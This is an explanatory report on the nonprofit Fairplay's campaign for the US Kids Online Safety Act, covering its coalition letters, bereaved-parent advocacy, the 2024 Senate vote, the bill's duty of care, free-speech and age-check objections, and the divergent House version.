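# Fairplay's campaign for the Kids Online Safety Act

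## Who is Fairplay, and how did it help bring the bill through the Senate in 2024?

Fairplay is a US nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children and against digital products built to hold their attention. Since 2022 it has helped lead the coalition behind the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill by Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. KOSA would impose a duty of care on online platforms, legally requiring them to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, including sexual exploitation, bullying and the promotion of suicide. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 on July 30, 2024. The House never voted on it, and Congress has since started again. On June 29, 2026, the House passed a version without the duty of care. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a version that includes it in early August, and as of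 August 12, 2026, the two chambers still had to reconcile their bills, according to Texas Public Radio's *San Antonio mother urges Congress to strengthen Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

### From television commercials to platform design

The group began in 2000 as the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood. Susan Linn founded it with educators, health care professionals and parents, according to CBC Books' *Campaign for a Commercial Free Childhood/Screen Free Week*. Linn had worked with the children's television host Fred Rogers, and described herself to Romig (2024), in *Kids identify with the puppets*, as a psychologist, ventriloquist, activist and author.

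Josh Golin, the executive director since 2015, joined the group as an intern in the early 2000s. He had worked at the film studio Miramax, where a promotional deal between a children's film and McDonald's made him think about commercial influence on children. When he joined, the group mostly fought television commercials and junk food marketing. Golin told The Hill, in *Keeping children safe in a rapidly changing digital landscape*, that the launch of YouTube Kids in 2015 led the group to focus on how platforms themselves work. In 2019, Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle federal allegations that YouTube had collected children's personal information without their parents' consent. The group and the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy organization, had triggered the case by filing a complaint together. Golin thought the settlement was too weak, but it changed his view of what was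 possible. Until then, the group had gone to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, mainly to win press attention or embarrass companies, with "zero faith" that regulators would act.

In June 2021 the group took the name Fairplay and announced a campaign for new federal rules modeled on Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which requires companies to treat the best interests of young people as a primary consideration when they design online services. Fairplay (2021) said it was using money from the Oak Foundation to organize a broad coalition to demand an American equivalent, bringing together advocates concerned with sexual exploitation, mental health, misinformation and screen time. The plan for a coalition and much of its argument therefore existed before KOSA did. The bill's future sponsors also knew the group. On May 18, 2021, its board chair, the Georgetown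 law professor Angela Campbell, testified on manipulative marketing to a Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired and on which Blackburn was the senior Republican (Campbell, 2021).

### A bill out of the Facebook Files

The sponsors got their opening in late 2021, when *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. In one, Instagram's own researchers reported that 32 percent of teen girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The company replied that such research showed its commitment to understanding difficult issues. After months of hearings, Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced KOSA in February 2022. *The Kids Online Safety Act's last stand* (Feiner, 2024), a long article for The Verge, traces these events in detail.

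A bill becomes law when the Senate and the House pass the same text and, normally, the president signs it. It usually goes through a committee first, and in the Senate the majority leader largely decides whether and when the full chamber takes it up. Bills still unfinished at the end of a two-year Congress lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. KOSA lapsed in January 2023 and again in January 2025. Winning a committee vote was fairly easy, but getting floor time before the deadline was hard, which explains much of Fairplay's work.

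### The letters of 2022 and 2023

On July 25, 2022, two days before the Senate Commerce Committee was due to consider the bill, 113 organizations wrote to its members. Fairplay led the effort with the American Psychological Association, the American Academy of Pediatrics, Mental Health America, the Eating Disorders Coalition, Common Sense Media and the Center for Digital Democracy. They asked the committee to send two bills to a full Senate vote: KOSA and COPPA 2.0, an update of the 1998 children's privacy law that would extend privacy protections to teenagers. According to Fairplay's *Leading advocates push lawmakers to pass children's privacy bills* (2022), their evidence included a report in which Fairplay's researchers found that Instagram was recommending posts that encourage eating disorders to children, some of them only nine years old. The committee approved KOSA unanimously that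 week, but the full Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

Blumenthal and Blackburn reintroduced the bill in May 2023, and the same seven organizations wrote again on July 18, with 213 signatories. They asked the Senate's leaders for KOSA alone, with quick committee approval followed by a vote of the full Senate. The statements in Fairplay's *Advocates urge Senate leaders to advance kids' online safety bill* (2023) suggest why such different groups could sign one letter. The pediatricians objected to autoplay and endless scroll. The psychologists also wanted researchers to have access to the companies' data, which the bill promised at the time. On July 27 the committee approved KOSA and COPPA 2.0 without opposition, and supporters again had to wait for a floor vote.

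The list nearly doubled, which shows that support had broadened. This is weaker evidence of pressure on senators, because the committee had also been unanimous when the list was shorter. Opponents gathered names too, and in November 2022 more than 90 groups, including the LGBTQ organization GLAAD and the Wikimedia Foundation, warned Senate leaders that the bill would push platforms to filter too much.

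### The survivor parents

Besides organizations, Fairplay brought together a smaller group that the campaign calls survivor parents, whose children died after harms that the families attribute to online platforms. Some already belonged to a Fairplay work group on online harms. They first visited Capitol Hill together in the fall of 2022, and on November 14, 57 bereaved relatives, nearly all of them parents, wrote to the leaders of both chambers asking Congress to pass KOSA and COPPA 2.0 before the end of the year. Fairplay organized the letter with the Eating Disorders Coalition and ParentsTogether Action, a parents' group. Fairplay's *Grieving parents urge lawmakers to pass online protections for children* lists the signatories with the names and ages of those who died. When the activists returned in October 2023, they brought a letter from 78 parents. By then they had met dozens of lawmakers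 and the bill had 47 cosponsors, according to Fairplay's *Grieving parent activists renew call for Congress to pass Kids Online Safety* (2023).

On January 29, 2024, Fairplay and David's Legacy Foundation, an anti-bullying charity in Texas, launched Parents for Safe Online Spaces (ParentsSOS), a network of about 20 families. The memorial on its website initially listed 19 children, aged 12 to 19. Fairplay's *Parents who have lost children due to online harms launch new education* (2024) sorts the deaths into suicides after cyberbullying or sextortion (blackmail over sexual images), accidents during viral challenges, and poisonings by drugs bought over social media.

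In each case, the link between the platform and the death rests on the family's account unless a court or an inquest has found it. Fairplay rarely makes that distinction in its releases. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026, but as KSL's *'Big Tech or families?' Parents heading to Washington to reignite fight for* reported, the case was about a young woman whom the platforms had addicted and harmed, and it did not decide what caused any of these children's deaths. Feiner notes that research on social media and young people's mental health is also mixed, with some studies finding benefits for teenagers with little support offline.

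The launch was timed to precede a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing two days later, where the chief executives of Meta, X, TikTok, Discord and Snap testified while parents sat behind them holding photographs of their children. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, pressed Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to apologize to the families, and Zuckerberg stood, turned round and did so. The parents and Fairplay's staff planned to visit congressional offices together the next day, according to Fairplay's *January 2024 Newsletter* (2024). The network usually worked this way, with Fairplay supplying the organizing, policy staff and press contacts, and the parents telling their stories. In the University of New Hampshire's *Kristin Bride '91 and Jennifer Libby '97 team up to advocate for*, Bride, whose son Carson died at 16, said such stories got lawmakers' attention because they made the effects "real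 for the legislators and their staffs."

Bride and Amy Neville, whose sons died on the same day in June 2020, also founded an annual Social Media Victims Remembrance Day, which bereaved families mark in Washington. Other parents testify, including Joann Bogard, whose son Mason died at 15 after attempting a viral challenge. She told senators in May 2026 that she had been advocating for KOSA for more than four years. In her written testimony, Bogard (2026) traces her advocacy to a promise she made to Mason while he was on life support.

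### Maurine Molak

Maurine Molak of San Antonio co-founded ParentsSOS with Golin. Until 2016 her only political activity was voting, according to a profile in the San Antonio Report. Her son David, a basketball player, began spending more and more time on social media and video games after an injury. Molak says this became a compulsion, and that he checked his phone in the middle of the night and stole money from his parents for in-game purchases. A group of students then harassed and threatened him for months by text message and on social media, and continued after he changed schools. Molak says friends reported the abuse to Instagram and got no response. David died by suicide on January 4, 2016, at 16.

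Molak helped found David's Legacy Foundation and turned first to the Texas legislature. David's Law, which passed in 2017, lets schools investigate cyberbullying that happens off campus. Molak says legislators weakened the bill to get it past lobbying by social media companies. A stronger version followed in 2021. Washington was harder, and she told Feiner that on her first trip there for KOSA, in 2022, she was "apprehensive, and really frankly nervous about it." She had one useful connection in Ted Cruz, her own senator and the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee. She thanked him publicly when the committee approved the bill in July 2023.

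Molak believes KOSA might have kept David from becoming so attached to his phone and would have required platforms to respond to reports of bullying within a reasonable time. By December 2024 she was on her 14th trip to Congress and worn out from repeatedly describing the worst time of her life. She told Feiner she found it hard to imagine doing it for another year. Texas Public Radio reported that she was still campaigning in August 2026.

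### From 62 cosponsors to 91 votes

After the January hearing, the campaign focused on Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then majority leader and controlled the Senate's calendar. On February 8, 2024, more than 250 families asked him for a vote in a letter that ParentsSOS ran as a full-page advertisement in *The Wall Street Journal*. The bill then had nearly 50 cosponsors, according to Fairplay's *After Landmark Hearing, Parents Look to Schumer to Move Kids Online Safety* (2024). A week later it had 62, more than the 60 votes needed to end Senate debate on most bills. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced the new total in *What They Are Saying* (2024), along with a revised text and endorsements from the NAACP, Microsoft, Snap and X.

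Schumer said he would work with the sponsors, but months passed without a vote. KOSA was competing for floor time with other business, including a foreign aid package and a bill on TikTok's ownership. In June, over Father's Day, ParentsSOS ran a billboard in Times Square, in Schumer's home city, that showed two of its members, Todd and Mia Minor, and called for a vote. Fairplay's *'Good Morning America,' New York Times spotlight survivor parents* describes the newspaper and television coverage that followed. In late July, just before the summer recess, Schumer scheduled the vote and combined KOSA and COPPA 2.0 into a single package. KOSA had 72 cosponsors by then.

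The package passed on July 30 by 91 votes to 3. The Hill's *These 3 senators voted against children online safety bills* includes statements from all three opponents. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, feared that the bill would lead to lawsuits against services that offer encryption or anonymity, and that a future administration would use it to press companies to censor gay, trans and reproductive health information. The Washington Examiner's *Children online safety bills breeze through Senate in rare bipartisan win* reported that he acknowledged revisions had made such misuse less likely. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, objected that the bill ignored online pornographers while giving the FTC a way to censor political and religious views. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to the duty of care, which he said would stifle free speech.

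### How much of this was Fairplay's doing?

Schumer gave the parents nearly all the credit. "These parents are the reason that we succeeded today," he told the chamber just before the vote, in remarks his office published as *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Senate Passage Of Bipartisan Kids' Online*. This is weak evidence on its own, because a leader at a moment of victory has every reason to be generous to grieving families, but news coverage gives it some support. Jalonick and Ortutay (2024), in *Senate passes bill to protect kids online and make tech companies accountable*, wrote for the Associated Press that Blumenthal and Blackburn had worked closely with parents while the bill was stalled. The San Antonio Report also said that the parents' stories had been credited with helping the bill win Senate support.

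The Commerce Committee first approved KOSA unanimously in July 2022, before the parents had made their first joint visit, so Haugen's documents and the hearings that followed are a better explanation for that early agreement. Golin called the later jump from nearly 50 cosponsors to 62 a testament to the parents, and it did come within about two weeks of the hearing. But it also coincided with the new text, which led GLAAD, the Human Rights Campaign and The Trevor Project to drop their opposition and so made the bill easier for Democrats to support. Nobody can separate the two effects on this evidence.

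Fairplay's influence was clearest in the five months after that, when the bill had enough votes to pass but no floor time. The advertisement and billboard targeted the Senate majority leader, who could schedule a vote, and he later said he had sat with the parents and heard their stories. The approaching recess may have mattered as much. Still, bills with broad support but no floor time usually expire, as KOSA had in 2022, and the parents made it more embarrassing to let that happen again.

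Fairplay was one of many organizations that supported the bill. On the day of the vote, Common Sense Media, a much better-known children's media organization, said in *Legislation to Protect Kids' Safety and Privacy on Social Media Passes U.S* (2024) that the issue had been a top priority for it for more than a decade. Blumenthal's office collected supporters' statements for the vote in *What They Are Saying*, with Molak's and Golin's at the top. The many others included Pinterest, the conservative Heritage Foundation, anti-trafficking charities and the youth group Design It For Us.

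There is less evidence about Fairplay's role in drafting the bill. Fairplay says it works with allies in Congress to craft legislation, and the British code it had promoted since 2021 rests on the same idea as KOSA, that companies should answer for how they design products for children. But Golin publicly thanked Blumenthal and Blackburn for drafting the bill. Blackburn said in August 2026, according to CT Mirror, that parent advocates had helped the two senators work on it for several years, without saying which parts of the text they had shaped.

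## What would the duty of care require, and do the objections to it hold?

Most of the dispute over Senate KOSA (S. 1748) concerns what its duty of care, which is about a page long, would make companies do. The Senate Commerce Committee approved Blackburn's substitute version of the bill by voice vote on August 5, 2026, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026). The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) summarized the amended bill later that month. On the duty, the harms and the knowledge standard, the summary matches the text that Blackburn and Blumenthal introduced in May 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025). The 2025 text is the best guide to finer points, such as exceptions and enforcement, though the substitute may have changed some of them.

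### The duty, step by step

The bill would cover social media and other sites built around user posts, as well as online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services, if minors use them or are reasonably likely to. It defines a minor as anyone under 17. The exceptions include email, ordinary text messaging, schools, libraries, nonprofits, business software, and news and sports sites whose videos relate to their own coverage. The nonprofit exception would apply to Wikipedia, whose parent foundation signed the 2022 letter against the bill. Universities are also exempt, but the higher education technology association EDUCAUSE wrote in *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act* that it was unclear whether they would have obligations when they use material from covered platforms on their own sites.

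The Act defines a design feature as anything on a platform that will encourage or cause minors to use it more often, for longer or more actively. The definition names infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications, rewards for time spent, badges, in-game purchases and filters that alter a person's appearance. It also names "personalized design features," which include recommendation systems that use people's personal data. Much of the free-speech argument depends on the inclusion of these personalized features.

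Platforms would have to take reasonable care, whenever they create or implement a design feature, to prevent harm to minors or reduce it. Reasonable care is a standard for conduct, so a company that took sensible precautions could meet it even if a child still came to harm. The duty applies only where a reasonable and prudent person would agree that the platform could have foreseen the harm and that the feature contributes to it. The list of harms is closed:

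- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviors
- depressive and anxiety disorders, if they have objectively verifiable, clinically diagnosable symptoms and relate to compulsive usage
- patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage
- physical violence, and online harassment serious enough to affect a major life activity
- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the distribution, sale or use of narcotics, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol
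- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

Compulsive usage means persistent and repetitive use that significantly affects a major life activity such as sleeping, learning or socializing.

The bill limits the duty in two ways. Platforms do not have to stop minors from deliberately searching for content, or from reaching information about preventing or coping with the listed harms. Government bodies also may not enforce the duty based on the viewpoints users express in constitutionally protected speech.

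The other main obligations are more specific, and most apply only when a platform knows that a user is a minor. Knowledge includes both actual knowledge and "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances," meaning that a reasonable person with the same evidence would have known. For known minors, platforms would have to limit contact from strangers, restrict location sharing, limit features such as autoplay by default and provide a way to opt out of personalized recommendations. Parents would get tools to see settings, limit time and restrict purchases, with fuller control for children under 13. Platforms would also have to answer reports of harm within 10 days, or 21 days if they have fewer than 10 million monthly US users, and faster in an emergency. Large platforms built around user posts would need yearly independent audits. Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat already offer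 some of these safeguards, but the Congressional Research Service notes that no federal law requires them to.

The FTC could enforce all of this. State attorneys general could sue over the safeguards, disclosures and audits, but under the 2025 text they could not enforce the duty of care or use a breach of it as the basis for a case under state law. Parents get no right to sue under the bill.

### An example: autoplay at two in the morning

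Suppose a video app shows clips that its users upload, plays the next clip automatically, and sends notifications through the night. A 14-year-old has been watching until two in the morning for most of a school term.

The FTC could easily show that the app is a covered platform and that autoplay and notifications are design features. Proving harm would be harder. One late night is not compulsive usage, so the agency would need evidence of a lasting pattern that had significantly affected the teenager's sleep or schoolwork. That evidence might come from the app's logs and from parents or teachers. The agency would not need to show clinically diagnosable symptoms unless it also alleged depression or anxiety, and even then the bill does not require a diagnosis. It would probably base its case on many teenagers, because the duty concerns how a company designs its product.

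The agency would then have to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the features contributed to it. Internal research like the research Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook would be strong evidence. Autoplay would not have to be the only cause, so the company could not avoid liability just by pointing to stress at home or to another app. Finally, the agency would have to show that the company did not take reasonable care. For example, it might show that the company could easily have paused notifications at night but chose not to because they brought teenagers back to the app.

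The company could reply that the viewing was heavy but not compulsive, or that it had tested night-time limits, switched them on for teenagers and added prompts to take a break. If the teenager had searched for each clip, the company could point to the protection for deliberate searches, though that would not help much with clips that autoplay chose. It could also argue that choosing the next video is an editorial decision, which raises the constitutional problem discussed below. Finally, it could argue that the complaint was really about other people's videos and invoke Section 230, the 1996 law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. Senate KOSA does not change that shield.

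The bill's less well-known safeguards section addresses the same features more simply, by requiring platforms to limit autoplay and notifications by default for users they know to be minors. The FTC or a state attorney general would have to prove only that the company knew the user was a minor, perhaps from a birth date on the account, and left the features on. They would not have to prove harm or causation. For autoplay, this section may therefore be easier to enforce than the duty of care. The duty matters more for features and harms that Congress has not anticipated.

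### How the duty shrank

The 2022 duty was much more open-ended. It covered "physical, mental, financial, developmental, or other material harms to minors" and listed examples. Blumenthal and Blackburn wrote committee amendments to strike that phrase and leave only the specific items (U.S. Senate, 2022). That answered the complaint that platforms could not know what they were liable for. By 2025 the sponsors had also tied depression and anxiety to diagnosable symptoms and compulsive usage, which makes it harder to bring a case over material that merely upsets someone.

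The revision of February 2024 mattered most to LGBTQ groups. Earlier versions had covered how companies operated their services as well as how they designed them. The new text confined the duty to design features and let only the FTC enforce it. Before that, an attorney general in a conservative state might have sued a platform on the theory that posts about gender identity made teenagers anxious. The revision won over GLAAD, the Human Rights Campaign and The Trevor Project. Groups that stayed opposed thought that companies would still remove contested material to be safe, and that a hostile FTC could use the duty in the way they had feared the states would. The rule against enforcement based on viewpoint, which the sponsors added in December 2024 and kept in the 2025 bill, addresses the second fear.

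Fairplay kept backing the bill through these changes. After the August 2026 vote, Golin called it potentially "the most important new law to protect children online in nearly 30 years" and credited the duty of care (LaCasse, 2026, *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*). In July, the survivor parents had sent the committee a letter asking it to take up the bill without amendments. They wrote that KOSA must make platforms "ensure" that their design choices do not cause or contribute to serious harms (ParentsSOS, 2026). That is more than the bill requires, since a platform could take reasonable care and still fail to prevent those harms.

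### Liability and lawful speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties organization, made the main free-speech case in a letter to the committee, *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). EFF argues that if a company faces liability whenever someone can link a discussion to anxiety, an eating disorder or drug use, its safest course is to remove the discussion. That could mean losing forums where people help each other recover. Senator Rand Paul made a similar argument in a speech before the 2024 vote, warning of a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences." The speech appears in the Congressional Record under *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024), the name of the unrelated bill that became KOSA's vehicle.

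Blumenthal answers that the bill concerns design and is "content neutral," CT Mirror reported. The bill's text gives him considerable support. A recovery forum is not in itself a design feature, minors may search for whatever they like, and the bill expressly protects access to resources about the listed harms.

I think that answer works for autoplay, notifications and badges, because a company can change all three without looking at any posts.

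It works less well for recommendation systems. If a feed contributes to a teenager's eating disorder, the cause is probably what it recommended, and the obvious precaution is to recommend less of that material. Software that demotes posts promoting starvation may also demote posts about recovery. EFF's prediction is therefore plausible for recommendations and the mental health items on the list, but weak for most of the other features. No company has yet operated under this duty, so how much they would remove is unknown.

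The effects would also differ among teenagers. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026) that social media restrictions in general may help some children and will almost certainly hurt others.

### Age checks

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the committee that the bill's incentive for age verification "endangers privacy and free expression for everyone," according to CADE's *Center for Democracy & Technology urges Senators to rethink approach* (2026). To identify minors, a platform may have to ask adults as well as minors for an ID, a face scan or bank records. EFF points out that hackers have already breached several companies that hold such data.

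The sponsors' reply is the bill's own disclaimer that nothing in it requires platforms to verify ages or collect age data they do not already gather in the normal course of business. But companies would still have a reason to verify ages to protect themselves, as EFF argued about the House package in *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online* (2026). The Congressional Research Service likewise expects that some operators might verify ages to be sure of complying with either chamber's bill.

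The pressure to sort users by age comes mostly from the safeguards, which depend on knowing who is a minor. The duty of care doesn't depend on this, and a company could meet it by making a feature safer for everybody. EFF itself would prefer the same privacy protections for all users. Companies that earn money from adults' viewing time may still choose to sort users by age, so the objection holds as a prediction of what companies will do, but the bill doesn't require them to do it.

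### Who would enforce it

Civil liberties groups also fear that officials would use the duty against material they dislike. The ACLU describes today's restrictions as part of a long history of limits on young people's expression, including 1920s rules against jazz in dancehalls in more than 60 American cities. Fight for the Future (2026), which has led coalitions against KOSA, said that enforcement by "a Trump FTC" would be a nightmare of censorship and surveillance, especially for LGBTQ youth. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Commerce Committee, raised a similar concern and accused the FTC of already targeting transgender children, but offered to keep working with the sponsors (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*, 2026).

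Under the 2025 text, state attorneys general could not enforce the duty of care. They could enforce the safeguards, which are much less about content. So one version of this objection, EFF's August 2026 warning that elected state attorneys general would decide what is appropriate for teenagers, looks wrong.

The worry about the FTC is harder to dismiss. The 2024 revision took enforcement of the duty away from dozens of state officials and gave it to one federal agency, whose commissioners the president appoints. The viewpoint rule would give a platform a strong defense if the agency targeted only posts that supported transgender teenagers. It is less clear that the rule would help if the agency said it was targeting a recommendation system that made teenagers anxious, or if it targeted a whole topic without taking a side. Even a platform that might win such a case in court could decide that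 an investigation was not worth the trouble.

### Design, speech and the First Amendment

Whether the duty survives in court depends largely on whether judges treat it as a rule about products or speech. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains three possible tests, which would also apply to the Senate bill. If a rule restricts no protected speech, the government needs only a conceivable rational basis for it. If a rule burdens speech without regard to its content, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the rule must serve an important public interest without burdening speech substantially more than necessary. Rules that single out speech for its content usually face strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass, under which the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

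Courts have found that some limits on design features do not restrict speech, which supports the sponsors' case on notifications and perhaps on autoplay. But platforms may be exercising their own First Amendment rights when they select and order what users see. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Federal Online Safety Legislation Hits Congress* (2026), describes KOSA as reaching both design features and "editorial decisions." Courts could therefore apply different tests to the same duty, depending on the feature and the harm in each case. The Center for Democracy and Technology considers the duty likely unconstitutional. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, also objects that the standards in KOSA and other bills are vague, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026).

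Rulings on state laws suggest a more ordinary risk, that courts could object to the bill's definitions. Utah limited design features that could addict minors, but a court blocked the law because its definition of social media made it a content-based restriction. Roll Call reported that laws in Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Nebraska and Virginia had failed partly over similar definitions. The Arkansas court objected that an exception for material not made by users favored film studios and established media over "the TikTok chef, and the citizen journalist." Senate KOSA has comparable exceptions. It exempts certain news and sports sites, and it treats streaming services that mainly show preselected programs as complying if they meet a shorter list of conditions. Congress could redraft those passages without changing the duty of care, but as written they are an obvious target for a legal challenge.

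States have won some cases. Appeals courts sided with Florida and Ohio, each by 2 to 1. In the Florida case, the majority found that the law was not based on content and that its age limits were suitably tailored. The majority in the Ohio case found that the law was based on content but upheld it anyway, calling parental consent a "marginal burden." Both laws concerned who may open an account, so neither ruling settles whether Congress can impose a duty of care on design.

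The Supreme Court has upheld age checks for pornography sites under intermediate scrutiny, but that ruling did not settle how far governments can go with general social media. Experts told Roll Call that they expect the state laws to reach the Court. It is also unsettled how Section 230 would apply to a claim about recommendations, and what evidence would be enough to imply that a platform knew a user's age. The FTC would have to publish guidance on that evidence, though it would not bind the courts. The guidance would be due within 18 months of enactment, when the law would take effect, so companies might not see it until the day they had to comply.

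## Why has the House not accepted the Senate's bill, and how has Fairplay responded?

### The House in 2024

After the Senate passed KOSA in July 2024, whether it reached the House floor depended on Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise, both Louisiana Republicans. Fairplay first pressed for the companion privacy bill, COPPA 2.0. On September 6, it and about 100 other organizations sent the House Energy and Commerce Committee a letter, *Advancement of the Children and Teens’ Online Privacy Protection Act* (2024), asking it to take up that bill by itself. The Senate had combined the two bills, but a separate House vote would have let COPPA 2.0 advance even if KOSA stalled. The committee approved a version of KOSA later that month, but Johnson and Scalise never scheduled a floor vote.

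Explaining his objection to a reporter in December 2024, Johnson said lawmakers had to be sure the duty of care would not "open the door for violations of free speech," according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. Feiner reported that House Republican leaders worried the bill would make large platforms remove more conservative content. LGBTQ groups had feared that platforms would remove their content.

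That month, the sponsors tried to address the objection by adding the rule against enforcement based on viewpoint. Survivor parents also came back to rally outside the Capitol. Johnson still did not hold a vote, and the bill lapsed in January 2025.

Supporters put more of the blame on lobbying. Casper (2026) reported in *Democratic Senators Oppose ‘Weak’ House Kids Online Safety Act* that Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, later argued that House Republicans had diluted KOSA under pressure from large tech companies. The industry does dislike the duty of care. But civil liberties groups shared Johnson's publicly stated reasons, and it is hard to tell from outside how much lobbying also influenced him.

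### Two bills with one name

Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced the Senate bill, S. 1748, on May 14, 2025, according to the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor. By October it again had more than 60 cosponsors. House leaders were reportedly preparing their own legislation when 408 organizations wrote to the leaders of both chambers on October 15, asking them to pass the Senate bill, which they identified by number. The signatories included Heritage Action, the NAACP and the American Federation of Teachers, according to Fairplay's *Over 400 Groups Urge Congress to Pass Kids Online Safety Act* (2025). Golin said both chambers could pass the bill "quickly and easily if their leaders simply allowed them to."

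In December 2025, House leaders went ahead with a different bill, House KOSA (H.R. 6484), which had no duty of care and would have overridden many state laws on children's online safety. On February 10, 2026, 40 state and territorial attorneys general told congressional leaders that they supported the Senate bill and could not support the House one. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, which sent the letter, they objected because states had led efforts to protect children online and the House bill would limit their ability to respond to new harms. They also thought that leaving companies to maintain "reasonable policies" was too close to the self-regulation that had already failed. The attorneys general of Tennessee and Connecticut, the Senate sponsors' home states, were among the four who led the letter.

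The text the House passed in June 2026 kept the original approach to harms but conceded on state law. The table compares this text with the version the Senate committee approved in August, mainly using the Congressional Research Service's comparison. The entry on who can enforce the Senate duty comes from the 2025 text.

| | Senate KOSA | House KOSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main obligation | Reasonable care in creating and implementing design features | Reasonable policies, practices and procedures, suited to the platform's size and complexity |
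| Harms | The four in the House bill, plus eating and substance use disorders, suicidal behaviors, certain depressive and anxiety disorders, and compulsive usage | Severe threats of physical violence; sexual exploitation and abuse; drugs, tobacco, gambling and alcohol; financial harm from deceptive practices |
| Platforms | Social media, online games, messaging apps and video streaming | Platforms mainly for sharing users' posts, with searchable accounts that others can follow |
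| Knowledge standard | Actual knowledge, or knowledge "fairly implied" by objective circumstances | "Know or should have known" |
| Replies to reports of harm | 10 days, or 21 for smaller platforms | 10 days for all |
| Stronger state laws | Allowed | Allowed |
| Enforcement of the main obligation | FTC only | FTC and state attorneys general |

The House and Senate bills differ most in the harms they cover. The House list would cover drug dealing through an app and probably most sextortion. It would cover cyberbullying only when it includes severe threats of physical violence, whereas the Senate bill also lists serious online harassment. The House list omits suicide and eating disorders, which have been central to the campaign since 2022.

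The House text is stricter in several other respects. The Congressional Research Service explains that a court would probably read its "should have known" standard to cover a company that failed to learn what a reasonably diligent one would have learned. That may push companies to look for signs of a user's age, while the Senate standard depends on what the evidence already implied. House KOSA also requires controls over direct and disappearing messages, which the Senate bill does not explicitly mention, and gives small platforms no extra time to answer reports. State attorneys general could enforce the entire House bill and seek damages for their residents.

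The Record reported that House leaders strongly oppose a duty that would expose the industry to "a raft of negligence lawsuits." It is not obvious where so many lawsuits would come from, because only the FTC could enforce the duty in the Senate bill.

### Autoplay under the House text

In the earlier example, autoplay and notifications kept a 14-year-old up until two in the morning. The app would probably be a covered platform under House KOSA if users can search for and follow each other's accounts and it uses their data for advertising or recommendations. The bill's definition of a design feature also lists "auto play" and notifications (Congressional Record, 2026).

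The section on harms would not help a regulator, because lost sleep and compulsive usage are not on the House list. The regulator would have to use the safeguards, which require a platform to limit design features that encourage compulsive usage by users it knows or should know are minors. If the app had the teenager's birth date and left autoplay and notifications unrestricted, the FTC or a state attorney general would have a plausible case.

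The company's best defense would be the House bill's definition of compulsive usage, which requires persistent, repetitive use that "substantially limits" a major life activity. Under the Senate bill, the use need only significantly affect one. The company could argue that autoplay leads to long evenings of watching but doesn't substantially limit a major life activity. It is unclear whether a regulator would have to show that the feature had this effect on a particular teenager or only that it tends to cause it.

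For autoplay on a social video app, the two bills could produce similar results, and the sponsors' description of the House version as "toothless" goes too far. The bills differ much more if the app's recommendations steer a teenager toward extreme dieting. The Senate bill would require the app to take reasonable care to prevent that harm. The House bill would require the app to let her opt out of personalized recommendations or limit certain categories, but if she left them on, the bill's section on harms would not apply. A film streaming service with the same autoplay would probably fall outside House KOSA, and the KIDS Act covers online games in a separate title.

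### From a party-line vote to a federal floor

The House Energy and Commerce Committee combined House KOSA with 11 other measures in the KIDS Act and approved it along party lines in March 2026. In the Senate, KOSA had not had a committee vote since its reintroduction. At a Mother's Day rally in Washington on May 12, dozens of supporters, including bereaved mothers, chanted "Mark it up!" at Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz. He promised to bring the bill before the committee but did not commit to a date, CT Mirror reported.

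In May, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and 44 other attorneys general warned the House that the KIDS Act could limit their authority to enforce stronger protections. In late June the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, announced a compromise that made the bill a federal minimum standard and left states free to pass stronger laws. It also added privacy protections for children and teenagers and a registry of data brokers, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026).

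The new wording would displace a state law only if that law conflicts with the federal one. Courts usually find a conflict when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a state law that barred gaming platforms from limiting users' financial transactions, which would probably be displaced. A state law giving parents more control than the federal bill requires might remain in force. The bill also expressly preserves state contract, tort and product liability law.

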